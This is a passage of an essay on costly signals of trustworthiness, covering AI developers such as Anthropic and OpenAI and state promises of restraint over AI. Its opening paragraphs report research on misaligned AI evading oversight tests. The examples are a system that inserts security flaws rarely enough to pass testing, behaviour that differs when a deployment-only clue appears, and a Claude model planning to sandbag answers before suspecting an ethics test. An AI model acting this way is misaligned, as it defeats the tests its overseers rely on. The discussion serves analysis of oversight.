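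That result depends on how much a misaligned agent loses by behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues consider a system that gains from each security flaw it introduces but loses nothing by writing secure code. More tests make this system introduce far fewer flaws but barely raise the chance of catching it. With 10 tests, its best policy is to introduce a flaw in one task in 11, which gives it a 39% chance of passing every test. With 1,000 tests, its best policy is to introduce a flaw in about one task in 1,000, and its chance of passing is still 37%. If it passes, it introduces about 10 flaws in its first 10,000 real tasks.

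Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can still screen the agent when it gets clues about whether it is in a test or in real use, provided that every clue it might see in real use also has some chance of appearing in each test. The method can fail if some clue appears only in real use. In one version of the model that Kovařík and colleagues discuss, a misaligned system behaves perfectly until it sees such a clue, so more tests make no difference.

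A human sender remembers earlier tests, so the overseer would have to keep him uncertain in another way, for instance by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues find that this can work too, but only if she can commit to the plan. The plan must sometimes require her to trust a sender after few or no tests, when she has little evidence about him. If she can change her mind, she will want to keep testing until she has better evidence. A sender who expects this behaves well until the last possible test, so she never gets that evidence.

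Good conduct in a test that the sender recognises shows that he knows what the overseer wants and can do it, but not what he will do when the test is over. Kovařík and colleagues mention the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast-copying programs from an evolving population by measuring copying rates during test periods. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly in those periods and quickly at other times. The programs had no intention to deceive, but the test had favoured those that behaved differently while it was running.

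A sender may behave well because he recognises a test. In one case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, the language model Claude 3.7 had read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its release. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, followed by a suspicion that the situation was a test of its ethics. It then submitted the correct answers. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have taken them as evidence of honesty. Bad conduct in a recognised test is still informative, because the sender misbehaves despite having a reason not to.

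### Questions to ask about a costly act

An observer who is deciding what to make of a costly act can ask:

- How many opportunists in the sender's position would have done the same?
- What did the act cost him after counting everything he stood to gain from it, and did anyone else bear part of the cost?
- Can he still cancel the promise or get his money back?
- Could he have done something else that an opportunist would have found harder to copy?
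- Did he know that someone would judge him by it, and how much did he stand to gain from a good impression?
- Could a single motive explain both this act and his earlier good conduct?
- Is the act evidence of good intentions, or only of wealth, skill, patience or sincerity?
- How much would the observer lose by being wrong about him, and can she limit that loss or try something smaller first?

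## Costly acts by AI developers and the states that host them

Companies that develop advanced AI often say they put safety ahead of profit. Outsiders can't see whether they mean it, and a company that doesn't mean it has good reason to say the same. A government whose companies lead in AI has a similar problem when it tells its rivals it won't use the technology against them.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to both problems in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Their publisher was CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They sort possible signals by Quek's four kinds of cost:

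| Kind of cost | Examples from AI |
|---|---|
| Tied-hands | Public promises to test models, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk | Test facilities, licensing and registration rules |
| Instalment | Continuing checks on AI systems, tools to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Research on models whose workings people can understand, work on investment standards |

An observer still has to ask whether an opportunist would take these steps too. A company may build a test facility because its customers want reliable products. Other governments may learn something about a state from the licensing rule it passes, but the rule doesn't help anyone distinguish one licensed company from another.

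Imbrie and colleagues want governments to practise sending and reading such signals in simulated crises, and to discuss them with allies and competitors before a real crisis. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that public and private messages are more powerful when they match, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. Signals can also do unintended harm. When the United States promotes AI that respects democratic values, for example, it may alienate partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy.

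### The delayed release of Claude

One of the study's three cases compares OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a "system card" describing the model's risks. Researchers welcomed the card, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it did little to show a commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a race. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster.

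Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues count the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost and conclude that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible.

But Anthropic could end the delay whenever it liked by releasing Claude, so the delay was evidence of restraint up to that point but did not guarantee more. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that it would release only "second-best" models. The post says that Anthropic later released models that it presented as frontier models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus.

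Restraint can also be easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. A company whose product isn't ready could describe an ordinary delay as restraint, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

OpenAI had shown similar restraint in 2019, when it called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical essay, points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the team that built GPT-2. Jack Clark, who publicly argued for withholding it, also went on to co-found Anthropic. The two delays may therefore reflect the same people's convictions. If so, an observer who had trusted OpenAI because of GPT-2 would have needed to reconsider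 that trust when they left.

### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the study appeared in October 2023. Futurism summarises a New York Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email, saying the study put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

Accounts of what followed differ. Toner later said that Altman lied to other board members to get her removed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes a New Yorker article in which an unnamed source said that board members compared notes and found that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded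 the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

The board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within five days, after staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The study was at most one cause of the dismissal, because Toner says the board was already discussing removing him and had distrusted him for years. Click2Houston (2026) reported that she and another former board member, Tasha McCauley, gave their accounts to a jury in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

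A director who praises a competitor in print risks her colleagues' goodwill. This risk makes it more likely that Toner believed what she wrote about Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that she was right.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon that required the military to follow the company's usage policy. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

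Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the dispute using a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

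Anthropic bore the cost itself. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He said hundreds of millions were at risk from defence work alone. Metz, of Bloomberg News, reported that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company.

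The company gave these figures while asking a judge for urgent help, so it had reason to stress its losses. It was more cautious in its prospectus for investors later in the year. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, the company wrote in the prospectus that government contracts brought in less than 1% of revenue and that it "may" suffer material losses. The main danger was therefore losing other customers, especially those that also worked for the government.

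The company also gained users. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States two days after the refusal, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term business effect unclear. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that the number of free users had risen by over 60% since the start of the year, though some of that growth must have come before the dispute. By 6 March, more than a million people a day were signing up, according to company figures in a second Fortune article (2026), but nobody knows how many of them became paying customers.

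To judge Anthropic's motives, an observer should count only the gains and losses it could have expected on 26 February. An unforeseen surge in downloads wouldn't make the refusal less of a sacrifice. The threatened penalty was already public by then, and Scott Alexander had warned before the deadline, in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (Astral Codex Ten), that the penalty could be fatal to the business.

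A company that cared only about profit might still have refused. It might have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the government had never used the label against an American company in this way. It might also have feared losing staff and customers who had chosen it for its reputation. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of profit-seeking ones would have refused, an observer who started from even odds should be 80% sure that Anthropic was sincere. If half of the profit-seeking companies would have refused for fear of losing staff and customers, she should be only 62% sure.

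Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* notes that Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to unrestricted use of its model in classified work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's punishment. These competitors are only a rough comparison for Anthropic, because they stood to win work that it was losing and so did not face the same choice.

### What supporters and critics made of the refusal

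Alexander wrote that he had more confidence in Amodei's other decisions if Amodei could stand firm at all. Just Security's article, also written before the deadline, said that Anthropic was showing that its safety commitments were more than rhetoric.

Wiblin (2026), who supports Anthropic, answers three of the critics:

- The investor Marc Andreessen accused people who had wanted government control of AI of hypocrisy for opposing it now.
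- The technology writer Ben Thompson thought it unrealistic to expect a government to tolerate a private company that set conditions on so powerful a technology.
- Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders should decide how the military operates, not corporate executives.

Wiblin replies that people can support some kinds of government control and oppose others, that Thompson treats what powerful governments are likely to do as if it were acceptable, and that a democracy doesn't force people to work on projects they object to. Someone could agree with all three critics and still think Anthropic meant what it said, because their objections concern whether the refusal was consistent, wise or legitimate.

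In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that a supplier that won't let the military use its software for weapons development is a risk to the military. Anthropic's refusal could both reassure Alexander and alarm Michael because it suggests that the company might put its principles ahead of a customer's demands.

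The courts also distinguished risk from motive. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations was illegal retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The law behind the second designation didn't require a bad motive, and the judges thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government had cited Claude's refusals of earlier requests as evidence. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

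Anthropic could still accept the Pentagon's terms, but it can't recover business it has already lost. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it.

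MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. If they are right, more companies that care about safety will give in to such demands, so giving in will be weaker evidence that a company doesn't care.

The refusal covered only two uses and was not a sign of general reluctance to help fight wars. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

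### Dropping the promise to pause

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its competitors did. Keeping the promise might have cost it a great deal of revenue. The company lost some of its good reputation by dropping it, but the public would bear most of any added danger.

Anthropic could cancel its promise to pause, so the promise's strength as evidence was limited by how embarrassing it would be to cancel. A company seeking only profit would cancel as soon as a pause looked likely and expensive. A sincere company might also cancel if it thought that pausing alone would only put less careful competitors in the lead. If, for example, 90% of profit-seeking companies and 60% of sincere ones would have dropped the promise, an observer who started from even odds should lower her estimate that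 Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 40%.

Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down, which fits the sincere explanation, but Anthropic gives up little by making the call unless others agree. Support for strict rules that bind Anthropic as well as its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity, but the Effective Altruism Forum post accuses the company of lobbying against strong regulation.

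The Pentagon dispute persuaded Alexander that Anthropic was being honest about a different risk. The company had recently published work suggesting that it was less worried than some researchers about AI systems seeking power, and he had wondered whether this was its real opinion or an excuse to drop expensive safety work. His inference is open to doubt, because a company could be sincere about surveillance and still find it convenient to believe that another danger is small.

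The Effective Altruism Forum post is much less trusting than Alexander. It argues that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly abandoned important safety commitments, and that people thinking of working there should treat it as an ordinary company racing to build more capable AI.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Including this warning in a document meant to attract investors doesn't prove that the company believes it, because such a warning makes it harder for investors to sue if something goes wrong. A company that cared only about money could have included it too.

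### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders prepare before less responsible developers had similar models.

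Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, and the customers it excluded also lost out. But the restriction had commercial advantages. *Release tension* suggests that Mythos needed so much computing power that Anthropic could admit new customers only as capacity allowed. Restricting access could also push customers towards Anthropic's own coding tools, because independent developers can't build products around a model they can't use. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its capabilities.

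The danger seems to have been at least partly real. Freedom Bunker reports that even Emil Michael, who calls Anthropic a supply chain risk, treated Mythos as a national security matter in May because it can find and patch software flaws. This makes the restriction more reasonable but reveals little about motive, since a profit-seeking company would also want to avoid blame for a wave of hacking.

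Anthropic could easily reverse the restriction, and it partly did within about two months. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An observer could learn more by finding out whether Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards or for computers. If the safeguards were ready in April and the company released the model only when it had enough computers, the commercial explanation would be more plausible. If it had spare computers in April and waited for the safeguards, the delay would be a real sacrifice.

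Later in June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic lost money this time too, but because it was obeying an order, the loss is not evidence of its intentions.

A wish to protect a reputation for safety could explain the delayed release of Claude, the refusal and the Mythos restriction. An observer who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if the three acts were independent would therefore overestimate their combined strength as evidence. The same wish explains dropping the promise to pause less well, because that damaged the reputation.

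### Can a powerful state promise restraint?

Rival governments may worry less about Anthropic's motives than about those of the United States. They may fear that AI will give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way in any conflict indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but an unconvinced rival might still fear it enough to start a war to prevent it.

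Sunk costs can't solve this problem in their model. Suppose that a war now would cost the United States 10, that peace is worth 0, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If a rival will attack unless it sees a costly signal, a restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will accept up to 110, because it avoids the war and gets to dominate later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. As in the one-round trust game, trust is worth more to the party that plans to betray it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

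A penalty for breaking the promise could work, as the fine did in the one-round trust game, but here it would have to be at least 100 to deter an aggressive government.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefits. Other governments normally use later dealings to punish bad faith, but they may have no way to punish a country that no longer needs them.

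Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But a quantity of chips that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. An aggressive government might also take the chips back by force, if it could do so before the host destroyed them.

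A stronger approach is to make an attack impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with one or weapons that can fire only in response to one. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*, and they describe several obstacles to it:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also rule out secret ones.
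- An AI system that never helped with an attack might still invent something that made one possible.
- It might also help to build a successor without the same limits.

The United States could also take some weaker measures now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest think that several such measures together might reassure a rival, though none would be enough alone. But new rules for AI weapons might also suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

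The Pentagon dispute gives rivals a reason to doubt limits that companies build into their models, because such a limit can reassure a foreign government only if that government believes Washington won't have it removed. Patell and Guest's paper is dated 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give up its two exceptions.

A rival needs less reassurance when it is less sure of the danger. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being overpowered, so it attacks if the chance of being overpowered is above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees an even chance that the United States would use it, American signals must favour restraint by 9 to 1 to prevent a war. Suppose instead that the rival sees only an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it first,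 and still an even chance that the United States would use it. The chance of being overpowered is then 12.5%, and signals that favour restraint by 1.5 to 1 are enough to lower it to 10%. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic, and it is the main reason they think restraint is worth trying.

They think the harder case would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs, though they don't say it is hopeless. One difficulty is that governments change. Suppose the rival is sure that the present American government is restrained but sees a 20% chance that an aggressive one will be in power when the advantage arrives. If the advantage is certain, the chance of being overpowered is 20%, twice what the rival will tolerate, and better evidence about the present government can't reduce it. To reduce it, a measure would have to bind a later government that might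 be strong enough to retake its chips and ignore objections.
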